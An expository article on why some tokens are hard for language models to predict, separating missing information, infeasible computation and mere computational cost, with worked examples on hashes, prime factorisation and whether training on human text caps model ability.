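# Computational and informational barriers to predicting text

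## Three reasons a word can be hard to predict

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model works with, usually a word or part of a word. Developers build models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by training a neural network to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, adjusting the network to improve its predictions. Other kinds of training follow, but the questions here concern the prediction stage.

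Almost any reader can predict that "Kenya" follows "Nairobi is the capital of", but other tokens are hard to predict, for one of three reasons. The preceding text may lack the information needed to determine the token, or it may contain that information in a form no realistic calculation could extract. In other cases the calculation is feasible but takes more work than the predictor does. These differences matter to an old dispute about whether a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because training can reward better predictions only where they are achievable.

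### How a prediction earns its score

The score for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a text reads "She filled the kettle and made some", and a model gives "coffee" a probability of 1/2, "tea" 1/4 and "soup" 1/4. If the next token is "tea", the score is 2 bits. Had the model given "tea" 1/2, the score would be 1 bit, and at 1/1000 it would be about 10. Lower scores are better. Some researchers use natural logarithms instead of base 2 and count in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The score also measures compression, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains. A sender and a receiver who share the model can transmit "tea" in 2 bits, so a model that predicts text well also stores it compactly.

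The loss is the average of these scores. Suppose writers continue the kettle sentence with "tea" half of the time and with "coffee" and "soup" a quarter of the time each. The model above then has an expected loss of ½·2 + ¼·1 + ¼·2 = 1.75 bits. A predictor that used the true frequencies would get ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits, the lowest possible expected loss. This minimum is the entropy of the continuation. The model's extra 0.25 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones.

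This split holds in general. Write X for the context, Y for the next token, p for the true conditional probabilities and q for the model's. Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), averaging both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid X)] \;=\; H(Y\mid X) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X)\big)\big].$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) depends on the data alone, so training can lower only the divergence, as *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) explains. The conditional entropy is therefore the information floor, the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach from the given context, even with unlimited computation.

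The floor on prediction loss depends on the context, and more context usually lowers it. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast. Counting which token follows each context is impractical beyond a few words, because the number of distinct contexts grows exponentially with their length. They instead trained networks on increasingly large samples of machine-written children's-style stories and of Wikipedia articles, and treated the loss at each context length as an upper bound that tightens as the sample grows. At the short lengths where the bound had settled, the part of the floor that more context can still remove shrank as a power of the length, with exponents of about 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. If those curves are right, doubling the context removes about 20 per cent of that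 part for the stories and 17 per cent for Wikipedia. However, the method gives only upper bounds on the floor, and for long contexts nobody knows how far above the floor a good model's loss is.

The divergence also needs dividing, because a model can fall short of the floor for two reasons. Fix a computing budget and let L be the lowest loss that any program within the budget can reach. Then

loss = information floor + (L − information floor) + (loss − L).

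The middle term is the computational gap, and the last is what the model has not yet learned. Suppose a context narrows the next token to two equally likely candidates, but the best program within the compute limit can narrow it only to four, and a half-trained model has a loss of 2.6 bits. The floor is then 1 bit, the computational gap is 1 bit, and the unlearned part is 0.6 bits. The total loss alone doesn't show this breakdown. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) makes the point that a poor predictor can have a high loss even on a target that its input fully determines, and that an input missing a needed bit leaves uncertainty even when the network preserves everything it received.

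### Three barriers

There is a missing-information barrier when the context does not determine the next token. For example, after "The referee tossed the coin, and it came up" in a match report, the next word is equally likely to be "heads" or "tails", so a predictor's average loss on that word is at least 1 bit. A better reader or a faster computer cannot lower that minimum. Only more text could, such as an earlier paragraph that named the team that won the toss and the side it had called.

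A barrier is infeasible when the context determines the token, or at least narrows it down, but no realistic amount of computation can extract the answer. Suppose a web page prints a randomly generated password in encrypted form, then the public key used to encrypt it, then the password itself. If the scheme always encrypts the same password the same way, the information floor is zero, because a reader could find the password from the text before it by encrypting every possible password until one matched. But if the password is 22 random letters and digits, there are about 2.7 × 10³⁹ candidates, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 10²³ years to try them all.

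A milder barrier is the amount of computation a prediction takes. For example, a supermarket receipt lists forty prices and then the total. The prices determine the total, so anyone with a pencil can work it out. A language model that has to produce the total straight after the last price must do the whole sum in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network with a fixed number of sequential steps. If it can first write a chain of thought, intermediate text with running subtotals, it can spread the work over many passes. The difficulty appears as a computational gap when the model is allowed too little computation for the sum, and as the unlearned part of the loss when the computation would suffice but the network hasn't learned a reliable way to add.

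Whether a computation is infeasible or merely slow depends on the computing power and time available to the predictor. Suppose the password in the earlier example is shorter and can only be found by guessing. The billion-a-second machine needs about a minute for six characters, two and a half days for eight, and around 27 years for ten. Ten characters are therefore out of reach for one machine, but a million machines would need only a quarter of an hour. Cryptographers usually distinguish computations whose time grows as some fixed power of the input length ("polynomial time") from those whose time grows faster. This distinction suits cryptography but is rather coarse for text prediction, because a problem can be beyond a network's single forward pass and still be trivial for a pocket calculator. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, suggest that finer distinctions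 probably matter too, such as the one between a network of fixed depth and one that can lengthen its computation with a chain of thought.

### Why entropy cannot tell them apart

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty since 1948, distinguishes the coin from the other two cases but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Conditional entropy is zero for the total on the receipt given the prices, for the password given its encrypted form, and even for a word that merely repeats the one before it. Entropy is defined using the true conditional probabilities, regardless of how much work it takes to compute them, which amounts to assuming a predictor with unlimited computation.

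Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, moved the limit on the predictor into the definition. They begin with a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that an observer may use, and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

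The first quantity, the conditional V-entropy, is the lowest expected loss that any rule in the family achieves. The second, the V-information, is how far that loss falls when the observer sees X (the symbol ∅ stands for seeing nothing). If V contains every possible rule, both reduce to Shannon's quantities. A smaller family can only raise the entropy, so if V holds the rules that a given budget allows, the computational gap is the V-entropy minus the Shannon entropy. If V is a family of realistic programs, the prices on a receipt carry nearly full V-information about the total, while the encrypted password carries almost none about the password.

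Processing a message can increase its V-information, although in classical theory it cannot increase the information the message carries. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common public-key scheme. For a family of ordinary language-processing rules, the message has almost no V-information about its topic until it is decrypted, when it has plenty. The computation has created usable information, which is roughly what people mean when they say they learned something by working it out.

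### Time-bounded entropy and learnable structure

V-entropy still leaves two things out, as Finzi and colleagues point out. It limits how long a prediction rule may run but ignores how anyone would find the rule. And it measures only what stays unpredictable, so it gives no account of what a predictor must learn in order to predict the rest. Their own definitions start from the two-part code, an old idea in statistics. To send a dataset to someone, first send a program that assigns probabilities to data of that kind, then send the data themselves in the code that those probabilities define. A longer program costs more at the outset and may save more later. Write X now for the whole dataset, |P| for the length of program P in bits, and 𝒫_T for the set of programs that run within a time limit T. The best program and its two costs are

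$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^{*}|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\big].$$

H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable to the best predictor within the time limit. S_T is the learnable structure, which Finzi and colleagues named epiplexity. It is the length of the program that such a predictor should learn in order to describe the data most briefly. When a context is given and only the continuation needs describing, as with a hash followed by its plaintext, a conditional form counts only the program and the code for the continuation. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) also uses this form.

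Invented figures show how the trade works. Three programs compete to describe a text:

| What the program has learned | Length (bits) | Loss per token (bits) | Total for 100,000 tokens | Total for 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 10,000 | 10 | 1,010,000 | 10,010,000 |
| Grammar as well | 200,000 | 7 | 900,000 | 7,200,000 |
| Subject matter as well | 600,000 | 5 | 1,100,000 | 5,600,000 |

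The grammar program is best for the shorter text, which has 200,000 bits of learnable structure and 700,000 bits of time-bounded entropy. In the longer text, a million tokens are enough for knowledge of the subject to save more bits than it adds to the program, so the learnable structure rises to 600,000 bits. But if the longest program runs slower than T allows, the grammar program is again the best available, and 2 million bits of real regularity in the longer text count as noise for this observer.

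Pseudorandom generators are at the other extreme. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues proved that for polynomial-time observers, the time-bounded entropy of such output is nearly the full length of the string, here close to a million bits, while the learnable structure stays near a small constant. The theorem describes what happens as seeds grow, and it assumes that such generators exist. Their existence depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Cryptographers believe one-way functions exist and rely on them, but no one has proved that they do.

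An experiment from the same work shows that, for trained networks, one of these two quantities can be high while the other is low. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step under a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Finzi and colleagues ran three such rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The information floor is zero for all three, since the first row and the rule determine the final row. Under rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under the chaotic rule 30, the loss did not fall at all, which corresponds to high time-bounded entropy and almost no learnable structure. Rule 54 produces recurring shapes that travel and collide, and the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure. A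 computer can run rule 30 almost instantly, since 48 steps on 64 cells take only 3,072 small updates, but the task was effectively infeasible for a network that had to give the answer directly.

The formal definition has a loophole because it ignores the time needed to find a program. If a company encrypts all its messages under one key, a program containing the private key can decrypt them quickly, and the key adds only a few thousand bits to the two-part code, no matter how hard it would be to find. Estimates made from actual networks are stricter because they count training time against the limit. These estimates show that learnable structure, the part that could make a model more capable, made up only a tiny fraction of the total information in samples of web text, chess games and small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was noise to the models. It is therefore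 hard to infer a model's capability from its loss, since nearly all of the loss comes from information the model can't predict.

### The supposed human ceiling

There is a reasonable mathematical argument for the belief that a model trained on human text cannot exceed the people who wrote it. Expected loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the data, so on this view training can at best produce a perfect copy of its human source. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, about this belief. Sutskever rejected it, arguing that predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it, and that a model with that understanding could extrapolate to how a person with greater insight than anyone in the data would behave. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published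 in the newsletter AGI Friday, was still arguing against the belief in 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known reply in 2023, which distinguishes producing text from predicting it. A person asked to make up nonsense words can say anything, and the result is by definition what a human would say. A predictor has to assign high probability to the particular nonsense this person is about to say, which requires inferring something about the person's mind. Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor may need more intelligence than the generator of the text, and that predicting a particular thing is generally harder than producing a realistic example of its kind.

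One example is a web page that lists hashes, the short, random-looking outputs of a one-way function, each followed by the plaintext it came from. Computing a hash from its plaintext is easy, but the hash comes first on the page, so the predictor has to recover the plaintext from it. Products followed by their prime factors pose the same problem. The results section of a scientific paper reports observations of the natural world, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Some passages took hours to write, but the model gets a fixed number of computational steps for each token. Human mistakes are another example, because a predictor that foresees someone's error need not be prone to it. In each case, the loss would keep falling as a predictor improved past human level, so the training objective does not limit it to that level. Yudkowsky put this strongly, calling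 the task harder than being a human, but he did not say that the models of 2023 had such abilities, and he took it as obvious that they would fail to factor products of large primes.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrated the argument with a historical example in 2025, in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s without finding the law of its motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from the same records. A model trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it modeled planetary motion, so training would reinforce the parts of it that did so, even though Brahe didn't know the law himself. They claim this only in principle and treat whether modern architectures,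 training methods and data are enough as a separate question.

Judging such claims requires a standard for "beyond human". Superhuman cognition here means inference from given evidence that is better than the best humans achieve from the same evidence. A model would qualify if it worked out the motion of Mars from Brahe's journal better than any astronomer could from the same pages, but not if it merely had a better sense of how often Brahe used a comma. The loss itself is a bad standard. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on ordinary web text and found the people consistently worse, even against GPT-2-large, a small and by then old model that nobody would call a better thinker. Outdoing each individual author is also too low a bar. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the output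 of simulated experts with different specialities to study how a model can outperform its sources. The routes they describe include averaging away the experts' errors and picking the right expert for each question. A model can go a long way by those routes while making only inferences that some human could have made.

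## A hash followed by the text it was made from

Yudkowsky's list of hashes and plaintexts is the standard example of text that no human could predict. A laptop can find some plaintexts from their hashes instantly, but no computer on Earth can find others.

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of almost any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a US federal standard, always produces 256 bits, which web pages usually show as 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. It cuts the input into blocks of 512 bits and puts each block through 64 steps that rotate, combine and add 32-bit numbers. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one letter flips about half of the output bits. Websites use such functions to avoid storing passwords. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who copies the stored hashes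 still has to find inputs that produce them.

A predictor that sees a hash and has to name the plaintext behind it faces the same task as the thief, which cryptographers call a preimage attack. A collision attack, which looks for any two inputs with the same hash, is easier because the attacker chooses both. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024), in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, list collision resistance among SHA-256's critical properties, since a collision could let someone swap one document for another.

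### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

In the definition that Finzi and colleagues use, a function f is one-way if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time but every polynomial-time algorithm A has only a negligible chance of inverting it:

$$\Pr_{x\sim U_n}\big[A(f(x))\in f^{-1}(f(x))\big]<\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The input x is a random string of n bits. The algorithm is given only f(x), and it succeeds if it finds any input with that output. "Negligible" means the chance of success eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k as n grows.

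Because x is random, the definition does not cover inputs from a short list, such as common passwords. It also allows a function to reveal part of its input. A function that copies the first half of x into its output and scrambles only the second half can be one-way, although anyone can read half of x. Cryptographers therefore often make the stronger assumption that a good hash function behaves as if someone had picked the output for each input at random.

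The formal condition on a pseudorandom generator G, with a random seed s of k bits and an output of n bits, compares how often a polynomial-time test D prints 1 on that output and on a string u of n coin flips:

$$\Big|\Pr_{s\sim U_k}[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr_{u\sim U_n}[D(u)=1]\Big|=\varepsilon(k)<\mathrm{negl}(k).$$

The cryptographer Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to saying that no polynomial-time predictor, given the output so far, can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. One way to build a generator is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key that serves as the seed. JAX, a software library for machine learning, makes its random numbers this way.

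Cryptographers have proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. No one has proved that either exists, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking a proposed plaintext takes one hash, so if all such problems were easy to solve, finding the plaintext would be easy too. The question was still open in late November 2026. By then a design-tool company had set 117 AI agents to work on it in public, as Maier (2026) described in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Basu and Sabin (2026) warned in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that a solution would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk, but this is true only of a proof that all these problems are easy to solve, and only if it came with a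 fast method. A proof that some of them are hard would not create that risk. It would also not establish that one-way functions exist, since a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in typical ones.

SHA-256 also has a fixed output size, whereas both definitions concern what happens as sizes grow. So even a proof that one-way functions exist would not prove that SHA-256 is secure. The reason to trust it is that people have tried to break it for more than twenty years and failed.

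### SHA-256 and the AI attacks of 2026

Cryptographers measure their progress against SHA-256 by attacking versions with fewer than its 64 steps. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, February 2026) describes the first preimage attacks on 46 and 47 steps. The previous record, 45 steps, had stood for a decade. The new attacks are theoretical, since they are faster than the 2²⁵⁶ trials of blind search but still far too slow to run.

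Collision attacks have reached fewer steps, but some are practical. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the work for a 36-step collision to about 2⁵⁸ operations, which a thousand machines, each doing a billion operations a second, could finish in under four days. A 38-step collision would take about 2¹⁰⁴ operations, or some 800 trillion years on one such machine, and at 39 steps their method fails for SHA-256.

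AI models also found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found in algorithms themselves, rather than in the code that runs them. One weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. It recovers the secret key of a small challenge version in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The other speeds up an existing attack on the cipher AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, but it covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data. In August, Naskrecki's *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026) reported that AI agents had found failures in eight published constructions.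 One was a specialised hash inside a signature scheme, for which the agents produced two readable messages of equal length with the same output. This collision has no bearing on SHA-256.

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the findings leave the US post-quantum standards unaffected. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions, and several of its approved versions use SHA-256. A practical way to invert SHA-256 would break those versions, so an undisclosed break of that kind looks unlikely, although the statement doesn't rule out smaller advances.

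Another reason to expect hash functions to hold out longer than other cryptography is that they have less structure to exploit. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, published in July, Aumasson (2026) argued that public-key schemes are clean mathematical objects, and that the structure that makes them useful also helps attackers. Designers of hash functions try to remove all such structure. BLAKE3, a hash function that Aumasson helped design, is a long run of additions, rotations and exclusive-or operations with no known simpler description, and specialists have already searched most of the ways to attack such a function. Aumasson was writing four months before the December statement and was confident that language models would break none of the established schemes, a forecast that now looks too broad. But the companies located the weaknesses they reported "in the underlying mathematics"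 and urged a move to standards built on different mathematics, which fits the distinction between structured schemes and hashes.

### The entropy of the plaintext decides

If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the best a predictor can do with a hash is test candidate plaintexts one by one. How much the hash helps then depends on how many candidates there are.

Suppose first that the plaintext is one of 10,000 common passwords, all equally likely. A predictor that ignores the hash has an expected loss of log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. A program that hashes every candidate and looks for a match reduces this loss to zero, and at a billion hashes a second it takes a hundred-thousandth of a second. The program's description is also short. If the instructions for SHA-256 take 10,000 bits, an invented but reasonable figure, the program saves that many bits after about 750 such pages.

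A language model cannot run 10,000 hashes in one forward pass, but it can memorise which hash goes with which password if the pairs appear often enough in training. Many websites prevent this by adding a salt, a random string mixed with the password before hashing and stored next to the hash. The same password then has a different hash each time, so memorised pairs are useless. If the salt is on the page, the search still takes only 10,000 hashes. A network without room for that search faces a computational barrier that has little to do with the strength of SHA-256.

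Now let the plaintext be a random string of 128 bits. In general, if there are N equally likely plaintexts and the predictor tests M of them, it finds the right one with probability M/N and otherwise has N − M left, so

$$\text{expected loss after the search}=\Big(1-\frac{M}{N}\Big)\log_2(N-M).$$

The billion-a-second machine can run 2⁴⁰ tests, about a trillion, in 18 minutes. With N = 2¹²⁸, the chance of success is 2⁻⁸⁸, about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. A success saves 128 bits, which adds 4 × 10⁻²⁵ bits to the average saving, and the candidates eliminated by a failed search add about a hundredth of that. The table shows how abruptly the average saving from the same search falls as the number of candidates grows.

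| Equally likely plaintexts | Loss without the search (bits) | Chance that 2⁴⁰ tests succeed | Reduction in expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 | certain | 13.3 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 40 | certain | 40 |
| 2⁵⁰ | 50 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.05 |
| 2⁶⁰ | 60 | about 1 in a million | 0.00006 |
| 2¹²⁸ | 128 | about 1 in 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The information floor is practically zero in every row. Even among 2¹²⁸ strings, the chance that another one shares the hash of the right one is only about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the floor is roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁹ bits. Nearly all of the loss that remains after the search is therefore computational gap, and the entropy of the plaintext determines whether closing it takes a lot of computation or is infeasible. Doubling the available computation extends the feasible search by only one bit of entropy. A million machines, each testing a billion candidates a second for ten billion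 years, would test about a millionth of the 128-bit strings.

This calculation treats the plaintext as one token. Real models predict it one token at a time, with the earlier tokens already given, so the end of the string is easier to predict than the beginning. Suppose the 128 bits are printed as 32 characters of 4 bits each. After 22 characters, only 40 bits are missing, and a predictor that could run 2⁴⁰ tests for every token would get the last ten characters right. The final character needs only 16 hashes. A feasible amount of computation is therefore enough to predict the end of the string, but the first 20 characters or so remain as unpredictable as before.

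Because a candidate plaintext is easy to check, the definition of time-bounded entropy needs a requirement about sampling. Without one, a program could assign probability 1 to a complete plaintext if its hash matches and 0 if it does not. This program would run quickly and score perfectly, even though it only checks a plaintext that someone else supplies. Finzi and colleagues exclude such programs by requiring that a program also be able to sample from its own distribution within the time limit. Language models meet this requirement because they assign probabilities to the next token before seeing it.

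### Why training teaches so little here

The theorem that Finzi and colleagues proved about pseudorandom generators gives exact bounds on the time-bounded entropy and the learnable structure of their output. Write G(U_k) for the n-bit output from a random k-bit seed, and c for a constant that does not depend on n. Then

$$n-2-n\,\varepsilon(k)\;<\;H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k))\;\le\;n+c,\qquad S_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k))\;\le\;c+n\,\varepsilon(k).$$

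The proof relies on the fact that a program that predicted the generator's output well could also distinguish it from random strings. For any efficient program P, an n-bit string passes the test if P encodes it in fewer than n − t bits, which means giving it a probability above 2^−(n−t). Probabilities sum to 1, so fewer than 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability below 2^−t. The generator's output can pass with probability at most ε higher, because otherwise the test would distinguish it from random strings. So the chance that P saves more than t bits on the output is below 2^−t + ε. Adding these chances for t = 0 to n − 1 limits the average saving to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … + nε, which is less than 2 + nε and gives the lower bound on the entropy.

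The bound on learnable structure follows from comparing P, the best program, with one that gives every n-bit string the same probability. That uniform program takes a constant number of bits to write down and encodes the data in n bits. The total for P, program plus encoded data, cannot be larger. Since P's code for the data already takes almost n bits, the length of P itself is at most a constant plus the tiny term nε.

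The theorem concerns generator output. Assuming that SHA-256 is one-way isn't enough to extend the theorem to hashes, because a one-way function can copy half of its input into its output. But under the stronger assumption that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, no realistic predictor can distinguish the hash of an unpredictable plaintext from 256 coin flips. The search calculation covers the plaintext that follows.

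A model can learn something from such a page. Suppose it treats each character as a token and at first spreads its probability evenly over the 95 printable characters, for a loss of 6.6 bits per character. Once it learns that hashes use only 16 characters, all equally often, its loss on the hash falls to 4 bits per character, a reduction of about 164 bits per hash. It can also learn that the hash ends after 64 characters and what kind of string follows. These patterns are easy to learn from examples and lower the loss on every page. After that, the best available prediction for the hash and for most of a random plaintext is to spread probability evenly over the possible characters, so the loss stays high and further training barely reduces it.

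The last few characters of the plaintext are an exception in principle, because a network able to compute SHA-256 could try the possible endings. That would save 4 bits on the final character alone. But a network that gets only half of the 64 steps right produces a result with no visible relation to the true hash, so it predicts no better than one that computes none of them. Training adjusts a network through many small changes that each have to lower the loss a little, and partial progress on SHA-256 doesn't lower it. The networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on the chaotic rule 30 made no progress on 48 steps, each far simpler than a step of SHA-256. A programmer can write out SHA-256 in an afternoon from its published description, and a model might well learn it from that description, but it has practically no chance of discovering it from lists of hashes.

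### Whether a tiny chance of success could still count

An even spread is the best prediction only if the model has no information about the plaintext, and arguably it always has some. Two participants in an online forum debated this using a text that begins with the hash of the passage after it. To predict the hash, a model would have to guess the whole passage and then compute its hash. If the passage came first, the model would only have to compute the hash. The participant who proposed the example argued that the task is infeasible by construction if the passage has enough entropy. The other replied that the passage is not wholly unpredictable, that raising the chance of a correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ is still a gain, and that a model could learn to guess and then hash predictable passages and apply the same strategy to the rest.

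The reply was that this confuses two ways of scoring. If all that mattered were whether a generated text had a valid hash, a strategy that succeeds once in ten billion attempts would beat random characters, which practically never succeed. But a language model is scored on every character. In a notation with 64 possible characters, an even spread gives the correct one a probability of 1 in 64, and backing a guess that is almost always wrong scores much worse. For example, a model that put 99 per cent of its probability on the guessed character would have an average loss of about 12.4 bits per character, against 6 for the even spread.

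The objector can answer that a sensible model would hedge. If its guess is right with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the model could give that guess a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ and spread the rest evenly. For a 256-bit hash, this lowers the expected loss by about 10⁻¹⁰ × (256 − 33 − 1.4), or 2 × 10⁻⁸ bits. If the success rate and the weight are both 10⁻²⁰, the gain is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. So the objector is right that the gain is never exactly zero and that it grows with the success rate.

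But training would almost certainly never find that gain, because all of it comes from the one page in ten billion where the guess is right. On every other page, the hedge slightly lowers the probability given to the actual text, so a training set of a million such pages would very probably contain only examples that reduce the weight on the guess. The two-part code leads to the same conclusion. If the machinery for guessing and hashing took 10,000 bits to describe, it would take about 450 billion pages to save that many bits.

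The suggestion that the strategy could spread from predictable passages is harder to dismiss. If the web contained many hashes of stock phrases, a network with enough sequential steps might learn to guess a phrase and hash it, and it could then try the same on any passage. But it would have learned this skill from the predictable passages, and guessing well and computing a known function forwards would not make it any better at inverting SHA-256. The first participant added that imagining a model strong enough to break SHA-256 already concedes Yudkowsky's claim, since the people who wrote the pages could not do that. The participant also said that a longer or different hash would then restore the barrier.

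## A product followed by its prime factors

Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors poses much the same problem as the list of hashes. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but no published method can recover them from a large enough product in a realistic time. If the list gave the same numbers with the primes first, a predictor would only have to multiply. Researchers can measure how much of the difficulty comes from the order by training one network on the lines as written and another on the same lines with the primes first.

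### The same total in either order

The entropy of a text doesn't depend on the direction in which someone reads it. By the chain rule, any two pieces of text X and Y satisfy

$$H(X)+H(Y\mid X)\;=\;H(X,Y)\;=\;H(Y)+H(X\mid Y).$$

The information floor for the whole text is therefore the same in both directions, and only its distribution over the tokens changes. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12. Someone reading forwards has nine equally likely possibilities for each factor, which is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats per factor, and then knows the product, so the total is 4.39 nats.

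Someone reading backwards starts with the final 2. Twelve of the 81 lines end in 2, so the loss on this digit is ln(81/12) ≈ 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve lines have the product 12, so the loss on the 1 is 1.10 nats. One of those four has 4 as its second factor, so the loss on the 4 is 1.39 nats. The 3 is then certain. The total is again 4.39 nats.

A predictor with unlimited computation would always get the same total in both directions. If two real networks get different totals on the same text, the difference must come from the computational gap or from what the networks failed to learn, because missing information affects both directions equally.

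### Primes below 100,000

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on larger numbers. They drew 100 million random pairs of primes below 100,000 and wrote each pair as a line with the smaller prime p, the larger prime q and their product. They padded the primes to five digits and the product to ten, and reversed the product's digits because multiplication is easier when it starts from the last digit. The line for 19 and 23 is 00019 × 00023 ↔ 7340000000. The multiplication sign took up three tokens and the arrow seven, which gave the network extra passes to calculate.

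They then trained two copies of GPT-2 Medium, a network with about 405 million parameters, one forwards and the other backwards. There are 9,592 primes below 100,000, which form about 46 million pairs, so the minimum loss for a whole line is ln(46 million) ≈ 17.64 nats. The table gives the total loss for each number, in nats.

| Part of the line | Floor, forwards | Loss, forwards | Floor, backwards | Loss, backwards |
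|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Whole line | 17.64 | 22.20 | 17.64 | 29.99 |

(The text of the paper gives the backward total as 30.2, but the parts add up to 29.99.)

The forward network predicted the primes as well as possible but learned to multiply only imperfectly. Its loss of 4.55 nats on the product is about what it would be if the network predicted eight of the ten digits with certainty and guessed the other two at random. The backward network did much worse, and its total loss was 12.35 nats above the floor.

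Most of that excess, 8.41 nats, is on the larger prime, q. A predictor that couldn't see the product would lose 8.98 nats on q, so seeing it reduced the network's loss by only 0.57 nats, less than one bit. The network could have achieved this without factoring, because q must lie between the square root of the product and 100,000. A product of 9 billion, for example, puts q above 94,800. If the primes were spread evenly over the range, knowing the size of the product would reduce the loss by 0.58 nats on average. The network had probably learned only to estimate the size of q from the size of the product.

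The loss on the product itself fits this explanation. Guessing ten digits blindly would give a loss of 23.0 nats. A predictor that used only how common products of each size are, and the fact that nearly all of them end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, would lose about 21.6 nats, and the network did hardly better at 21.56. By also using the fact that these products are almost never multiples of 3, it could have reached about 21.2. The network did not memorise the lines either, although roughly nine in ten of the possible pairs appear somewhere in 100 million random draws. Given both the product and q, however, it predicted p almost perfectly, so it had learned to divide.

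### Small numbers and cryptographic ones

A short program can factor any of these products by trying the 9,592 primes in turn, which takes about ten microseconds at a billion divisions a second. The experiment therefore demonstrates either a shortage of available computation or a failure to learn. It does not show that factoring these products is computationally infeasible.

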